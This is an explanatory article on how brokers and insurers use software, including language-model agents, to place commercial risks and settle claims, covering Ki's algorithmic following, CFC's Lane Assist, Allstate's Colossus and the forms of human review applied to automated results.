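# Automated negotiation between brokers and insurers in underwriting and claims, and human review of the results

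## How insurance is placed and claims are settled, and where software and people act

Automated negotiation in insurance is the use of software to do some or all of the bargaining over an insurance contract or a claim. Before cover begins, a broker, who represents the insurance buyer, finds insurers and negotiates with an underwriter, the person or system that decides for an insurer whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. After a loss, an adjuster investigates the claim and negotiates payment on the insurer's behalf, sometimes with the claimant directly and sometimes with a lawyer or a second insurer. Software is used at both stages, for tasks ranging from reading documents to committing an insurer to a contract. How much people check its work varies greatly between arrangements.

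### Placing a commercial risk

Suppose a food manufacturer wants £100 million of cover against fire and other damage at its factories. A shop or household can buy a policy from one insurer, but for larger risks no single insurer may be able or willing to cover the whole amount (Financial Conduct Authority, *Demand-Side characteristics*, 2019), so a broker has to assemble the cover from several. Much of this business goes to London. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Wholesale Insurance Broker Market Study* (2019) estimated London market premiums at roughly £60 billion in 2017 and found that almost all of this business passes through brokers, who earn a fee from the client, a commission from the insurers, or both.

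The broker begins with a submission, a file that describes the factories, their value, their fire protection and their past losses. It has to meet the buyer's legal duty to disclose the risk fairly. HMRC's *Lloyd's Manual* outlines the next steps at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where syndicates of investors, each run by a firm called a managing agent, take on risks. The broker discusses premium, terms and conditions with an underwriter. If both remain interested, the underwriter proposes to accept a percentage of the risk, and the broker takes the proposal back to the buyer. If the buyer wants to go ahead, the broker prepares a "slip" with the details of the insurance, and each participating underwriter signs it.

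Most of the bargaining happens during the discussion between the broker and the underwriter. The underwriter may ask whether the factory walls contain panels that burn easily, or when an engineer last tested the sprinklers. The underwriter then quotes £400,000 a year, with the manufacturer bearing the first £250,000 of any loss. The broker counters at £350,000. They might agree on £370,000 if the manufacturer bears the first £500,000 instead. They can also negotiate exclusions, limits and the wording of individual clauses. When the underwriter is satisfied and the client accepts, the underwriter binds, which means committing the insurer to cover on the agreed terms.

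That first underwriter is usually the lead. The lead insurer negotiates price and wording, and follow insurers take further shares of the same risk, usually on the lead's terms. In 1810 a broker told a parliamentary committee that underwriters would follow a colleague whose judgement they trusted. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* (2026), which draws on 41 interviews and 60 survey responses, reports that followers now rely on the lead for claims, wordings and the structure of the cover. Followers that want to lead usually price the risk themselves, while those that only supply capacity may do much lighter checks if they trust the insurers named at the top of the slip. Interviewees universally rejected "blind follow", in which an insurer accepts the lead's price and terms without assessing the risk itself.

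Brokers can collect more capacity than they need. If the underwriters in the example offer shares totalling 120% of the risk, and every share shrinks in proportion, a lead who offered 20% ends up with about 16.7% (20/120). That is £16.7 million of the cover and about £61,700 of the premium. The reduced share, called the signed line, is the legally binding one, according to *The Underwriting Lifecycle*, a guide from the software firm Buckhill.

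Insurers do not need to have this conversation for every risk. Under delegated authority, an insurer permits another firm or system to bind cover on its behalf within written limits. At Lloyd's, a firm with this permission is called a coverholder, and the document that grants it is a binding authority. Underhill and Mills, in a legal text on these agreements, note that the coverholder can usually accept risks within the limits without first consulting the insurers. According to Lloyd's *Coverholder Guide* (2021), there are more than 4,000 local coverholders worldwide, each working under terms that specify the types of risk, the maximum cover and the total premium. Brokers can similarly use placement facilities, for which underwriters commit capacity in advance to a whole class of risks. The Financial Conduct Authority found that 8% of premium went through facilities and that brokers earned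 higher commission on average there than in the open market, which could tempt a broker to use a facility when it does not suit the client.

Both devices matter for automation because people negotiate the framework once, and the individual contracts then need little or no bargaining. A program can apply written limits about as easily as a coverholder can. Insurance Times describes algorithmic following replacing days of emails and phone calls to follow insurers. Lloyd's, in its *Delegated Underwriting Guidance*, calls this "Digital Follow" and defines it as the use of rules or algorithms to deploy follow capacity in line with a lead underwriter's terms and pricing.

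### Settling a claim

Settling claims is the other half of the business. For example, a driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a red light has two claims to make, one to their own insurer for the repair and one to the other motorist's insurer for a neck injury.

After the driver gives notice, an adjuster interviews the people involved, inspects the damage and looks at police reports. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, the adjuster in the United States then writes a report, a claims examiner reviews it, and once the examiner approves the claim, the adjuster negotiates and settles it. The Bureau says an insurer's adjuster tries to save the company as much money as possible, while a public adjuster, whom claimants can hire themselves and who takes a percentage of the settlement, tries to get the highest payment.

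Injury claims involve the most haggling. According to AllLaw's *How the Insurance Adjuster Determines an Injury Settlement Offer*, the adjuster asks for medical bills, proof of earnings and tax returns, and makes no offer until they have everything needed to value the case. The claimant's side sends a demand package containing the documents and the sum requested. According to a guide from Nolo, a publisher of legal advice for the public, the letter in the package should include the reasons the other motorist was at fault, the diagnosis and treatment, and the injury's effects on the claimant's life.

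Nolo's *How Personal Injury Settlement Negotiation Works* describes the next step as a routine of bluffing that may take only two or three emails or calls. The claimant asks for a high figure, say $60,000. The adjuster finds fault with the claim and offers $15,000, partly to learn whether the claimant is in a hurry. The claimant drops to $50,000, the adjuster rises to $28,000, and they settle at $35,000. Each side has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. If the claimant would take no less than $30,000 and the insurer would pay no more than $40,000, any figure in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the haggling decides who gets more of the $10,000 difference. A negotiator who reveals a reservation value early tends to settle at it, so both sides keep theirs secret, and a negotiating program has to do the same.

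For the repair claim, the insurer pays $8,000 of a $9,000 bill, and the driver pays the $1,000 deductible. The insurer can then pursue subrogation, which means recovering what it paid from the party at fault or that party's insurer. In Washington State, the demand must include the driver's deductible, and a driver who was partly to blame gets back only a percentage of it, according to *Your rights when you file a claim*, from the state's Office of the Insurance Commissioner.

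Two insurers then negotiate with each other. A former manager of more than 200 subrogation and arbitration adjusters describes the work in Tractable's *A subrogation adjuster's nine-to-five*. Demands arrive through a shared online depository, and an adjuster takes 15 to 30 minutes to check one, or days if the case needs someone who knows repair costs. Most match the receiving insurer's standards and are approved immediately. The insurers negotiate the rest by phone, often over differences in policy. For example, one insurer pays for the manufacturer's own parts on a nearly new car, and another budgets only for alternatives. Tractable sells software for this task, so its timings may overstate the case for buying it, but the description of many routine approvals and fewer real disputes is useful.

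### Five steps, and what software can do in each

The factory placement and the car claims follow the same steps. The parties exchange information, each values the risk or the loss, they trade offers and counteroffers until they accept, and then someone executes the agreement by issuing a policy or sending money. Software can take over any of these steps for one party, but how far it can do so for both parties at once varies by step.

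| Step | Software on one side | Software on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | A program reads the submission or medical records that a person sent | The two firms' systems pass data in a common format |
| Valuation | A model prices the risk, or estimates a repair from photographs | Each side runs its own model and keeps the result private |
| Offer and counteroffer | A program issues a quote or a reply, and a person answers it | A neutral rule compares two hidden bids, or two programs bargain |
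| Acceptance | A program accepts anything within set limits | Each program has authority to commit its own side |
| Execution | The insurer's system issues the policy or the payment | Linked systems record the contract and move the money |

Joint automation is technically easiest at the start of the process, where the parties all want accurate data, and at the end, where they all want correct paperwork. In between, their interests conflict. A firm that automates acceptance also gives up its last chance to stop a bad agreement before it takes effect.

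Four different kinds of system are used at the bargaining stage. The simplest is a rule that produces a take-it-or-leave-it quote. The buyer answers questions and a formula returns a price. Changing the deductible produces a new quote, not a concession on the old one. The Lloyd's Market Association, in *The Growth of Enhanced Underwriting in the Lloyd's Market* (2025), uses the term "pure algorithmic underwriting" for the version in which no human takes part in the decision. Digital Follow is similar, except that the program accepts or declines terms that a lead insurer has already negotiated.

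A sealed-bid rule, by contrast, belongs to neither party. The claimant and the insurer each enter figures that the other cannot see. If the figures overlap or come close enough, the software declares a settlement, commonly halfway between them. If not, neither side learns the other's figures. One web-based design for claims takes three offers from each party. The parties do not talk or argue the merits, so the rule suits disputes in which only the amount remains open.

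In a third arrangement, the software gives information only to the side using it, and a person decides and negotiates. It might show an underwriter a risk score, or show an adjuster which items in a demand exceed company standards. The Lloyd's Market Association calls this "augmented underwriting" when it is used in placement, and the people it interviewed thought it would be key to a strong lead proposition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects claims jobs to fall 6% between 2025 and 2035, from about 390,000, partly because software can calculate a claim amount from photographs.

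The newest kind of software converses with the other side. A software agent is a program that acts for one party in a negotiation. (In insurance, "agent" alone may mean a licensed salesperson or, at Lloyd's, the firm that manages a syndicate.) A language-model agent is a software agent built on a large language model, which reads and writes ordinary text and can use tools such as a pricing system or an email account. It can ask why a figure is so high or offer a larger deductible in return for a lower premium, but it can also concede too early. In an agent-to-agent exchange, software agents act for both sides.

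Much of what firms call automated negotiation is automated quoting or information exchange, as in insurance for individuals. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer* cites a trade-press count of more than 100 insurance apps waiting to launch inside one popular chatbot. Those already live offer price comparison and early-stage quotes in the chat. One sends the customer to an ordinary website to buy, a pattern Deloitte describes as "converse here, transact elsewhere". An app that asks about a driver's mileage in plain English and returns five prices saves the driver from filling in a form, but no insurer has changed its price through negotiation.

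### Four forms of human review

Firms that automate any of this usually say that a person reviews the results. This can mean at least four arrangements, which differ in when the person reviews cases and how many they review.

Under prior approval, a person must accept each result before it takes effect. On some Lloyd's claims, a follow insurer serves as "claims agreement party" and reviews what the lead has negotiated. The lead usually cannot settle without its consent. This protection is expensive, and the market has cut back on it, so most Lloyd's claims now need only the lead's agreement. The protection also depends on the reviewer's attention, which can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

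In exception review, a person sees only the cases that the system or a rule picks out. Lloyd's advises managing agents that use Digital Follow to keep such manual controls, including triggers that refer unusual risks to an underwriter and the power to override or pause the program. The market has long treated human delegates in much the same way. A coverholder with authority to pay claims can very rarely decline one without referring it back. The weak point of exception review is the trigger, because a person never sees an error that doesn't set it off.

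In a sample audit, which comes later still, a person examines a selection of results that have already taken effect. Lloyd's coordinates about 800 audits a year of coverholders and the firms that handle claims for its syndicates. The managing agents choose which parts of a standard scope to examine, and an auditor visits the firm to check whether it has kept to its binding authority. An auditor who finds a mispriced class of business can get the practice changed, but customers already hold the mispriced policies.

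With review on appeal, a person checks a result only when an affected party asks. Lloyd's requires every coverholder to have a complaints procedure, so a policyholder who thinks a claim payment is too low can have someone reconsider it. This is the cheapest form of review for the insurer, but it puts the most work on the customer, who has to suspect a mistake and ask for a review.

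## Systems in use when insurance is placed

Almost all public information about live placement systems comes from the companies that run or sell them. A company's account is fairly good evidence of what a system does and where a person has to approve its work, since the brokers who deal with it daily would notice a false description. It is weaker evidence of how well the system works, because the company chooses what to measure, often leaves out the number of cases, and has little reason to publicise its mispriced policies.

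### Ki, which follows a lead in ten seconds

Ki, a syndicate at Lloyd's that only follows, leaves more to software than most of these systems do. It launched in late 2020 with $500 million from Blackstone and Fairfax and an algorithm that it developed with support from University College London. Ki (2024) describes how a broker uses it. Suppose the broker for the food manufacturer has agreed a premium of £370,000 with a lead underwriter, who takes 20% of the risk. The broker logs in to Ki's platform and fills in some details of the factories. The slip must already include one of the "nominated" syndicates that Ki recognises as leaders in that class of business. If it does, and the class is eligible, Ki always offers a share, and the algorithm decides how large. The offer can arrive in ten seconds, whereas Ki says the market usually takes two to three weeks. An offer of 5% would commit Ki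 to £5 million of the cover in return for £18,500 of the premium.

Brokers do not negotiate with Ki in this process, since the main thing left to decide is the size of Ki's share. Ki says this benefits brokers by leaving them more time to negotiate with the lead insurer.

More than 50 machine-learning models contribute to the decision, and language models help to extract data from old policy and claims documents. In an undated post on the Lloyd's website, Ki's algorithm team says it trained its models of risk quality on records from Ki and from Brit, the Lloyd's insurer that set Ki up. The models therefore learned partly from business that human underwriters chose. The team also says that when a request comes in, the algorithm has access to every policy Ki has written and every quote that brokers have not yet taken up. If brokers have asked that week about six warehouses beside the same river,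 the algorithm can shrink the offer on a seventh before anyone has bound the first six. Human underwriters who quote separately, in different classes and from different files, would struggle to do that.

People set the algorithm's limits and oversee the portfolio. For example, they give the algorithm less room to vary its share on new business, because Ki has less data on a risk it has never covered. The portfolio underwriting and portfolio management teams monitor what the algorithm writes and can adjust it. In its descriptions of the system, Ki does not mention anyone who approves individual offers or say how often a person steps in. Only the lead underwriter, who works for another insurer, has certainly studied the factories. Ki prices every risk, so it does not practise the "blind follow" that people in the London market reject, but it could still miss an error by the lead in the contract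 wording.

Other insurers now use the same platform. Insurance Journal lists Beazley, QBE, Aspen and Travelers as "capacity partners", with Tokio Marine Kiln joining as the fifth in 2026. A broker can therefore collect shares from six syndicates in one place. Tokio Marine Kiln is offering capacity only in selected classes. Such limits matter because, without them, a flaw in a shared model could affect all six syndicates at once.

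### What Ki's results can show

Ki managed $1.11 billion of premium in 2025, of which its own syndicate wrote $905.5 million and its partners $205.5 million (Ki, 2026). Quotes to brokers rose by 11.6%, and adjusted profit before tax rose by 74% to $171.4 million. In the first half of 2026, Ki managed $804.4 million of premium, and its adjusted profit rose by 22% to $75.6 million (Mixides, 2026). This premium is substantial for a follower without a human underwriter on each quote, but it is only between 1% and 2% of the premium written at Lloyd's.

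The usual measure of underwriting quality is the combined ratio, which Lloyd’s (2026) defines as claims plus operating expenses, divided by earned premium. An insurer that earns £100 in premium, pays £55 in claims and spends £36 on commission and running costs has a combined ratio of 91%. A ratio below 100% means an underwriting profit. Ki also publishes an adjusted ratio that excludes the one-off costs of separating from Brit.

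The table compares Ki's ratios with those of Brit and the whole market. Brit's ratios come from its *Interim Results for the six months ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and Coverager's *Brit posts $652 million profit*. The annual figure for the whole market comes from Lloyd's *Full Year Results 2025*.

| Combined ratio | Full year 2025 | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ki, adjusted | 91.3% | 92.6% | 85.4% |
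| Ki, unadjusted | 95.7% | 95.9% | 88.2% |
| Brit | 89.3% | 95.2% | 89.5% |
| Lloyd's market | 87.6% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

Ki did worse than both Brit and the market in 2025, even on the adjusted figure, and better than both in the first half of 2026. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the algorithm works. In 2024, however, Ki wrote that its 2023 performance, including a combined ratio of 89.7%, validated its approach to digital underwriting.

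Disasters and prices also affect every insurer's combined ratio. In the first half of 2026, major claims cost the Lloyd's market 6.8% of premium, down from 10.4% a year earlier. Without major claims, the market's ratio rose from 82.1% to 84.0% because prices were falling. Had major claims stayed at 10.4%, the combined ratio would have been 94.4%, worse than the year before. Some of Ki's improvement probably also came from lower major claims. Brit, which has human underwriters, improved by 5.7 points over the same period, compared with Ki's 7.7.

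The ratio also partly reflects the lead's work, because the lead negotiated the price on which it depends. Araullo (2026), in *Ki posts major profit jump in first year as standalone insurer*, notes that Brit remains a nominated lead for every class Ki writes. The ratio also depends on how future claim payments are counted. The table counts them in full for both Ki and Brit. If Ki instead reduces them to their present value, its ratio for the first half of 2026 is 75.6%, up from 73.8%, so on that basis the same six months look like a deterioration.

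A fairer test would compare Ki with a hypothetical follower that took the same fixed share of every eligible slip. Suppose two risks each carry a premium of £100,000, and claims come to 40% of premium on one and 80% on the other. A follower with 5% of each pays out 60% of its premium in claims. If Ki's algorithm had taken 8% of the better risk and 2% of the worse one, it would pay out 48%. The difference of 12 percentage points would measure how well the algorithm chose risks, because both followers had the same leads, prices and weather. The calculation needs data on each contract, which headline results do not contain. It also needs several years of data, because one hurricane can outweigh the effect of choosing risks well.

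Market conditions may soon test the model. Araullo reports that prices across Lloyd's fell 3.5% in 2025 and that Lloyd's has warned of pressure on follow insurers as brokers place more business through facilities. Ki's chief executive, Mark Allan, says the company was built to do well at every stage of the price cycle.

### Automatic quotes for small American businesses

Software can also quote directly to a broker when there is no lead insurer to follow, at least for small and fairly standard risks. Applied Systems' *Applied launches new agentic email to quote submission channel* (2026) announced such a product in August 2026. Applied Systems sells software to brokers and insurers, and in September 2025 it bought Cytora, whose programs read and sort submissions. When a broker emails an insurer about, for example, a bakery that wants liability cover, Cytora's software extracts the facts from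 the email and its attachments, classifies the business, applies the insurer's underwriting requirements and obtains a price. The broker receives a quote, a refusal or a referral in the same email thread within minutes, without anyone at the insurer handling the intake.

The product covers only lines for which the insurer already has an automated quoting service, including general liability, workers' compensation, commercial vehicles and cyber. What it adds is therefore mostly the ability to read untidy emails. The referrals amount to exception review, but Applied Systems does not say how many emails end in a quote, a refusal or a referral.

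Applied Systems' *Applied Announces Submissionless Commercial Insurance Experience with Travelers* (2026) describes a second Applied product, which works without email. The software finds policies due for renewal in a broker's records, sends the data to the quoting services of participating insurers and returns the quotes to the broker's system before the broker has asked for any. Travelers, a large American insurer, was the first to sign up. In *The renewal process nobody wanted to touch*, Lucas (2026) reported on 8 October that a Cytora initiative for offering existing risks to new insurers had gone live the week before, apparently referring to the same product.

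Here both the broker and the insurer use automated systems, but the broker's system only sends facts and the insurer's only returns a price. The broker can still use the quote as leverage with the current insurer. Through the link, an insurer that previously saw only the risks a broker chose to send can now see many more of the broker's risks. A Travelers executive said that visibility into a broker's full renewal portfolio, combined with the company's own data, gives it "a meaningful competitive advantage".

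### CFC's Lane Assist, where an underwriter approves every quote

CFC, a specialist insurer in London, announced a pilot of similar technology, called Lane Assist, on 21 April 2026 and believed it to be the first of its kind in specialty insurance (CFC, 2026). In seconds, the program extracts the data from a broker's email and builds a recommended quote from CFC's existing underwriting rules. The pilot began with a small number of real, low-complexity submissions for new cyber policies. An underwriter reviewed and approved each recommendation before CFC issued anything, so this is a clear case of prior approval. CFC disclosed no performance targets, according to *CFC pilots agentic AI system that underwrites in seconds* (Araullo, 2026), so outsiders had no standard by which to judge the pilot.

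CFC seems to have gone well beyond the pilot since then. In August, CFC's *4 changes helping brokers deliver more value to clients* (2026) described Lane Assist as something the company had introduced and no longer mentioned a trial. Databricks' *Reinventing operational scale through agentic underwriting*, an undated account from a data-software supplier, describes a CFC system in production that handles new business and renewals in several countries. It does not name Lane Assist, but the description fits.

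According to Databricks, CFC divided an underwriter's work into roughly a hundred small decisions and gave each to a specialised software agent, which has to support its recommendation with evidence. One agent turns the written underwriting guide into instructions a machine can follow. Others extract data, calculate tax or draft "subjectivities", which are conditions the client must meet, such as proving that it backs up its files. The agents work inside CFC's existing underwriting platform, with the same rules, controls and audit records as the human underwriters. The underwriters make the final decision, send the quote and negotiate the price.

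One agent continuously monitors live quotes to keep the other agents in line with how underwriters actually behave. This is sensible at the start, since written guides go out of date. But it could become circular if underwriters mostly approve what the software drafts, because the live quotes will then increasingly be the software's own work and agreement with them will prove little.

Databricks gives an average of about 14 minutes from email to quote, at no more than a tenth of the previous cost. O'Hanlon (2026), in *CFC's AI-augmented underwriting cuts costs tenfold*, attributes the same cost figure to CFC itself, in October. The "seconds" in the April announcement referred to a recommendation, so the two times do not conflict. If both describe the same system, most of the wait now comes after the software has produced its draft, perhaps while an underwriter gets to it. Databricks does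 not define the cost, and a quote that costs less to produce can still be a bad one. It will take years of claims to show whether these policies were priced correctly.

*CFC transformation chief on making change work for brokers* (Davis, 2 December 2026) reported that every CFC quote still needed an underwriter. The amount of attention each quote gets may change, however. CFC wants to triple its revenue without hiring more staff, and Databricks expects underwriters to produce two to five times as many quotes. An underwriter who finished ten quotes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day had 45 minutes for each. At five times the volume, that falls to nine minutes, including time spent negotiating and talking to brokers. Nine minutes may be plenty, since much of the old 45 was spent typing. But a quote could be described as "reviewed by an underwriter" whether the underwriter read it carefully or just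 clicked to approve it.

Other firms use software only to assist their staff. Luckham (2026), in *Marsh launches AI-powered broker tool*, reported in September that the broker Marsh had launched Broker WorkBench to assist its brokers in the London market. Davis (2026), in *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*, writes that software at the insurer Hiscox shows underwriters more data about a risk, but they still make the decision. Better information may well change the terms that brokers and underwriters agree on, but they still negotiate those terms themselves.

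### Plans for software agents on both sides

If Marsh's brokers and Hiscox's underwriters each have capable software, the obvious next step is to connect the two programs. Artificial Labs, a London firm that sells placement software to brokers and insurers, set up a research arm called AgLabs for this purpose in February 2026. Artificial (2026) describes a design in which each software agent represents one party and works within that firm's rules and data. The two agents exchange, check and clarify information, then pass the outcome to people for approval. The company supports its case with a survey of the London market, in which it found that most submissions reach underwriters incomplete.

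In the factory example, the underwriter's agent would detect that the submission gives no date for the last sprinkler test and request it from the broker's agent. The broker's agent would find the engineer's certificate and send it. If there were no certificate, it would alert the broker, who would have to call the client. People currently do this by email over several days. David King, a co-founder of Artificial, argues that insurance professionals should not spend their time "chasing missing data".

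Artificial says that decisions and accountability will stay with humans. But clarifying a risk is hard to separate from negotiating over it, and Artificial includes negotiation in the layer of work AgLabs will address. Suppose the underwriter's agent asks whether the factory walls contain combustible panels. A truthful yes may add £50,000 to the premium. The broker has to disclose the risk fairly but can present it skilfully, for instance by mentioning in the same message that the client will replace the panels in March. An agent that answers instantly and literally could weaken the client's position before any person has seen the exchange, while one that answers too favourably could leave the client with a policy the insurer later refuses to honour. The person approving the outcome would catch these errors only if they also read the messages.

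Artificial announced a research programme but no live placement. Separately, ACORD, which sets data standards for the insurance industry, announced in May that AI agents could use its data-exchange products to analyse and coordinate insurance transactions (*Insurance Industry Is Now Agentic AI-Ready with MCP Architecture*, 2026). The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common method for linking AI programs to outside data and tools. The announcement shows that agents can be connected, but not whether anyone has let them negotiate.

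Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani builds the infrastructure for selling insurance inside chatbots, makes the boldest claim. In *Stock Shock*, Divine quotes him as saying that a buyer's AI and an insurer's AI can now build a custom offer together "for every kind of risk and every kind of business line". He also told Divine that some businesses already have procurement agents that automatically look for new quotes at each renewal, and that AI agents may be ringing insurers' call centres without anyone noticing. These are an interested party's observations, with no named buyers. Even if they are accurate, a program that collects quotes is doing what a comparison website does, which is not negotiation.

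There appears to be no documented case yet of a broker's software agent and an insurer's software agent placing a live commercial risk by negotiating with each other. Firms may be running private trials, and the models available at the end of 2026 can hold such a conversation. The obstacles are more likely to be authority, trust and law than technical ability, including the question of whether software that sells insurance needs a licence.

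### Compliance gates in a prototype

For firms that let agents act without prior approval, *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) proposes building stops into the route that a submission takes through the system. The prototype, for American commercial property and vehicle insurance, has 11 software agents, which parse documents, score risks, check rules, look for gaps in cover, set a price and write an explanation. A submission reaches the pricing agent only if it passes the rule check. Ordinary code enforces six of the ten rules as hard stops, so a language model cannot override them. The other four produce warnings, which lower a confidence score. A score below 0.80 also sends the case to a person.

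Singh and Bhowmick follow one invented submission through the system. The applicant is a courier firm with three vans, whose main driver has a drink-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident in three years. Two major violations trigger a hard stop, so after about three minutes the system sends the file to an underwriter with a recommendation to decline and no calculated price. A single language model given the same file in one prompt missed the problem and quoted $5,200.

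On 20 synthetic cases, the prototype reached the right decision in 70%, against 75% for the single prompt. It caught all six hard-stop cases, while the single prompt caught five. But it got only two of the six warning cases right, and two of the four in which low confidence should have sent the file to a person. Twenty cases are too few to rank the systems, and the databases the agents consulted were stand-ins that returned random data. The code that enforces the hard stop is reliable, but it acts on a number that a language model extracted from a document, so if the model reads three violations as one, the hard stop is not triggered.

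### Whether routine decisions should stay human

Senior people at these companies tend to say that software should inform underwriting and leave the decision to a person. Sellers (2026), in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*, attributes that view to Justin Camara, who heads CFC's American business. Davis (2026), in *AI should handle submissions, not underwriting judgment*, reports a similar view from Tatum Fish, a strategist at Cytora. That article was published two weeks after Cytora's parent launched a product that sends quotes and refusals by itself.

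These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the insurer's staff wrote the rules for small commercial policies in advance. One can therefore say that people still exercise the judgement, but at an earlier stage, as they do under delegated authority. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person should look at each case afterwards.

There is a strong argument for having people handle complex risks. Farah Ismail of the broker and consultancy WTW told Divine that specialty and commercial risks need made-to-order cover, more underwriter judgement and more negotiation of terms. Past data may contain few comparable risks, and a newly drafted clause may have no precedent. The buyer of a large policy can also ask a human underwriter to explain a price and then argue for a different one. Even Vullierme expects people to keep handling complex risks in the short term. An analyst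 told Divine that Gallagher, a large broker, had looked at $500 million of the premium it places for individuals and very small businesses and judged only $200 million of it more exposed to AI. After commissions, that was about 1% of Gallagher's revenue.

Cost is one argument for letting software settle routine risks. Singh and Bhowmick put the manual work on a typical submission at about 40 minutes. An insurer that wins one in five of the policies it quotes for would therefore spend 200 minutes of underwriting work on each sale. At $60 an hour that is $200, which is acceptable on a premium of $50,000 but too much on one of $1,000. If all submissions were handled manually, many small firms would get a slow answer or none.

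Ki also argues that algorithms improve the quality of underwriting because they treat identical risks identically, whatever the underwriter's mood or opinion of the broker. An algorithm's owner can test it against a simulated hurricane or fall in prices before a real one occurs, and can later audit which data it used. These are real advantages, but consistency also spreads mistakes. If a program misjudges bakeries, the error affects every bakery it assesses until somebody notices, rather than only one underwriter's customers.

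Much of the dispute is about how often underwriters change the software's drafts, and whether the changed quotes turn out better. Neither CFC's announcement of the pilot nor Databricks' account of the later system gives the rate of changes. A low rate, such as one quote in 500, would be hard to interpret, because the drafts might be excellent or CFC's underwriters might have stopped reading them. CFC could find out which by adding a few drafts with deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many the underwriters catch.

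## Systems in use when claims are settled

Insurers used software to guide their claim offers long before they used it to follow lead underwriters, and in one case regulators examined the results. Newer systems write to the other side and negotiate with it, and nearly all the evidence about them again comes from the companies that sell them.

### Colossus and the adjuster's offer

Colossus is a program that estimates what an injury claim should settle for. Allstate, a large American insurer, used it to guide adjusters' offers after car accidents. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*, the program has about 600 codes for types of injury, each with a range of settlement values. An insurer that buys such a program first holds a "benchmark session", in which adjusters who know a region help value hypothetical claims.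 The results set the program's initial "tuning", which the insurer can later alter, for example by removing unusual settlements from the database.

These choices can change an offer substantially. Suppose an insurer has settled five similar neck injuries for $8,000, $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $32,000, an average of $14,000. If a manager removes the $32,000 settlement as an outlier, the average falls to $9,500. There may be a good reason to remove it, such as a second injury that nobody coded. But the adjuster who handles the next neck injury sees only the lower average.

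In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states after an 18-month examination organised through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates American state regulators (Insurance Journal, 2010). The examiners found that Allstate had failed to tune the Colossus program uniformly across its regions, according to Automotive Fleet. A New York official told the trade press that the program had been a "black box to regulators". Regulators found irregularities but no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims" (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* records the same conclusion and adds that Allstate's management needed to oversee the program more closely.

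The two findings are compatible. If the ranges are 10% too high in one region and 10% too low in another, the company doesn't underpay on average, but people injured in the second region still get less than they should.

According to CLM, a trade body for claims managers, Allstate had 180 days to change how it tuned and audited Colossus and how it instructed adjusters to use the program, and the lead regulators were to conduct annual examinations for five years. The Consumer Federation of America (2014) called the examination "flawed and ineffective" and said the agreement contained very little substantive change. In an earlier alert, the federation acknowledged some improvements, including a requirement to use sources other than Colossus when making offers, but argued that regulators had apparently ignored evidence that Allstate set out to cut payments and turn claims into a "profit center".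 Outsiders cannot easily resolve the dispute because access to the findings was tightly restricted, which the federation also objected to.

Every Colossus result went through an Allstate adjuster before it reached a claimant, which was a form of prior approval, and the claimant or the claimant's lawyer then had to agree to the settlement. Neither the adjuster nor the claimant's side was in a position to notice bad tuning. An adjuster in a region with low ranges would see offers that all looked consistent with one another. Only someone who compared regions could find the fault, so the regulators' remedy relied on audits.

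### Demand packages written by software

Claimants' lawyers now also have software. According to Verisk, which sells claims software to insurers, a demand package that once took days to compile can arrive in minutes, with a deadline meant to push the insurer into a fast settlement. Mingopoulos (2026), in *The AI Arms Race in Claims*, an article sponsored by the software firm Wisedocs, writes that law firms are producing demands at volumes that would have been unthinkable two years earlier. Both companies stand to gain if insurers believe they are falling behind.

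Other accounts agree but do not measure the change. Snape (2026), in *Is insurance defense falling behind in litigation's AI arms race?*, describes a widening technology gap in lawsuits over commercial vehicles. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, attributes higher payouts to lawyers' use of data and AI, and begins with the experience of a lawyer who defends insurers. Michael Kelly Injury Lawyers, a Boston firm that represents claimants, announced in June 2026 that it had put more than 2,500 cases through a platform called EvenUp and cut its review of medical records from weeks to seconds. The announcement's headline credits AI with raising settlement values tenfold. That would turn a $20,000 settlement into $200,000, more than many American drivers' liability insurance would pay. A firm could also report such a rise because it had started taking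 on more serious injuries, even if its drafting had not improved.

The effect on workload is easier to believe than the effect on payouts, because demands have become easier to write and adjusters still have to deal with each one. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 demands a month and each takes an adjuster two hours to read, for a total of 2,000 hours. If the number of demands doubles and the insurer buys software that halves the reading time, its adjusters still spend 2,000 hours a month.

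Verisk's product for this work summarises long demands, removes duplicate pages, flags unusual billing by medical providers and recommends a settlement range. An adjuster reviews its output and decides, so a person approves the insurer's response before it goes out. The law firm is responsible for the demand it sends. But the firm may have used one program to summarise the medical records and another to write the demand from that summary, and the adjuster may then read a summary of the demand. An error at any stage, such as a missed earlier injury, could reach the negotiation without either side having looked at the original page.

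Adjusters have complained about summaries of this kind. TechSpot, citing reporting by Wired, describes a former claims employee at a major insurer where the AI system for first reports of losses often sent claims to the wrong department with faulty summaries. It also cites a Glassdoor analysis in which 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest rate among the occupations analyzed. Employees who mention software in a review are probably the ones it annoys, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the tools fail.

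### Mighty, where the claimant has the software

Mighty, a New York company, offers software that negotiates with insurers for injured people without a law firm in between. LawNext, a legal technology news site, described the service in January 2026. The claimant describes the accident and uploads the police report and medical records, or lets the software obtain them. The software uses large language models and a set of rules written by injury-claims specialists to produce a "Live Estimate" of the claim's value. With the claimant's permission, it then sends the insurer a demand package and negotiates. Unlike a sealed-bid site, it has to justify its figure to the insurer. The service is free for claimants, and Mighty earns its money from lawyers, who may pay a fee when it sends them a client.

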